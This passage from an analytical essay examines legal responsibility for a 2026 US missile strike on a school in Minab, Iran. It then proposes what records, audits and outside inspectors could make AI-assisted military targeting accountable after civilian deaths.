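In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike on the school and that it was a war crime, according to Le Poidevin (2026), in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence", according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes its finding that the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

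The mission and Orenstein were partly considering different offences. Orenstein considered the crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects. The mission found an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians, and interpreted "wilfully" to include recklessness. It found that American forces meant to hit this building, but did not find that they meant to kill children. In law, an attack is indiscriminate if it isn't directed at a specific military objective, even if the missile is accurately aimed.

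They also had different evidence, because CNN's report that commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence appeared in July, four months after Orenstein's article. If accurate, the report weakens his assumption that commanders had no warning. It is much stronger evidence of recklessness than of knowledge, because an officer who dismisses a warning that a target needs rechecking knows that the target may be wrong. It doesn't show that anyone knew the building was a school, so it would probably not satisfy a court that requires proof of knowledge.

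But the mission attributed this awareness to "the US", whereas a criminal prosecutor would have to identify an officer who saw the warning, knew that it applied to this target or to most of the list, and had the power to order a check. The published accounts don't name one. The mission's finding therefore supports the responsibility of the United States more than a case against any individual. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission reached its finding without a reply from Washington, although its investigators wrote three times, as Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

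The legal debate continued in November. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined whether the available evidence showed a violation of the law of war. They addressed American accountability separately in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. The distinction matters because the United States could owe reparation even if no prosecutor ever identifies a guilty officer.

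Minab comes close to a real responsibility gap. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 had the knowledge but no authority over the strike, while the commanders had the authority but may not have known about the school. The case also carries the risk Elish describes. Orenstein thinks someone could face a court martial if investigators can trace the failure to update the data to a specific person. That person might be a junior officer whose name is on a database entry, because a decision by several senior commanders to skip the rechecks would be harder to attribute to one of them.

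Orenstein also raises the question of whether officers could have reassessed the strike after the first missile, and the answer could lead investigators to different people. By his account, three missiles hit the compound, and after the first one the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second missile then hit. If officers could see the result of the first missile in time to stop the next, their failure to reassess might be a separate breach. If they had programmed all three in advance, investigators should find out who decided that nobody needed to check the results between missiles. Investigators would need the launch times and any video that reached the officers.

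The Pentagon's inquiry may not answer any of this. Kumar describes it as an administrative investigation, led by a general from outside the chain of command involved, to establish facts and recommend further action. She notes that similar inquiries after earlier strikes didn't consider whether war crimes had occurred. Some of the delay may be legitimate. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law isn't suited to giving the public quick legal clarity after an attack kills civilians. But a slow inquiry is useful only if the evidence is preserved until it ends.

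### What to record

Before anything goes wrong, an army has to decide what to record. The table lists seven records for the courier unit and what each could show after the merchant's death.

| Record | What to preserve | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Score, date and place in the queue | How strongly the software had flagged him |
| Data and model | Copies of the inputs and the exact software version | Whether the fault lay in the data or the pattern |
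| Reviewer's screen | Everything on display, including warnings and the dates of sources | What she could have known |
| Time | When she opened each document, and how many cases she had that day | Whether a proper check was possible |
| Reasons | Her explanation, written before the attack | Why she thought he was a courier |
| Dissent | Objections and warnings, and who overruled them | Who knew of the risk |
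| Threshold | Who set or changed it, and the error rates they saw | Who accepted the expected mistakes |

The threshold record is easy to forget because nobody sets a threshold for a particular target. Without it, investigators looking into the merchant's death will probably consider only the analyst. The record should also include staffing, daily quotas and the name of the officer who approved them.

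To keep the software version, the army has to save the old model and the data it used. If engineers retrain the detector every month, a later version may give the merchant a low score, and without the old model nobody will be able to reproduce the mistake. For an agent built on a language model, the army also has to save the instructions, the agent's memory at the time and every document the agent retrieved, since the agent may give a different answer when it is run again.

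The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American forces had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply office, shows the value of recording dissent. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that an intelligence officer had questioned the target beforehand, but that his doubts hadn't reached senior managers. The agency later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees. A log that sent every objection to the person approving the attack might have prevented the bombing, or at least shown who approved it despite reading the objection.

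These records could also make people less honest. An analyst who expects a prosecutor to read her notes may write as little as possible, or copy a paragraph that a lawyer has approved. Aviation deals with this problem by separating safety investigations, which aim to prevent the next crash, from proceedings that assign blame. An army could similarly protect analysts who promptly report their own mistakes. That protection shouldn't cover deliberate or reckless killing, or keep the family from learning what happened.

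### Who could inspect the records

Armies have good reasons to keep targeting files from the public. The merchant's file might identify the informant who named him or reveal which telephone networks the army can intercept. But those reasons don't justify keeping the file from every outsider.

An officer from outside the unit can see everything and knows how the systems work, but she belongs to the same department and may depend on the same superiors for promotion. Legislators on defence and intelligence committees can examine secret evidence in closed hearings, but those allied with the government may not want to ask for it. Judges can read documents in private, although American officials can try to withhold them by claiming disclosure would endanger national security.

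Foreign and international investigators usually get the least access to evidence. Reuters reports that the UN mission's mandate includes preserving evidence for possible legal proceedings, but the mission can't preserve American files it has never seen. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* calls for investigators to examine how AI may have been used at each step, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions, and to publish the results. To do that, investigators would need access to Maven's logs as well as pictures of the crater.

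A permanent inspectorate with security clearance would be more useful than one that a government appoints after a scandal. It should be able to choose files at random, including files on people the analysts rejected, and report to the legislature without the army's permission. It could publish error rates and the number of objections that commanders overruled.

The army could also keep its records secret while making them hard to alter without detection. Each day, software would calculate a short digital fingerprint of the log and send it to the inspectorate. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the merchant, but if anyone later changed a word in the log, the log would no longer match it. A match wouldn't show that the original entries were true or complete, so inspectors would still need to interview the analysts and compare the log with other evidence.

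The merchant's brother would probably never read the file, but the inspectors could tell him whether anyone had looked for the shop licence. The army could compensate him without waiting for a court to decide which officer was guilty.
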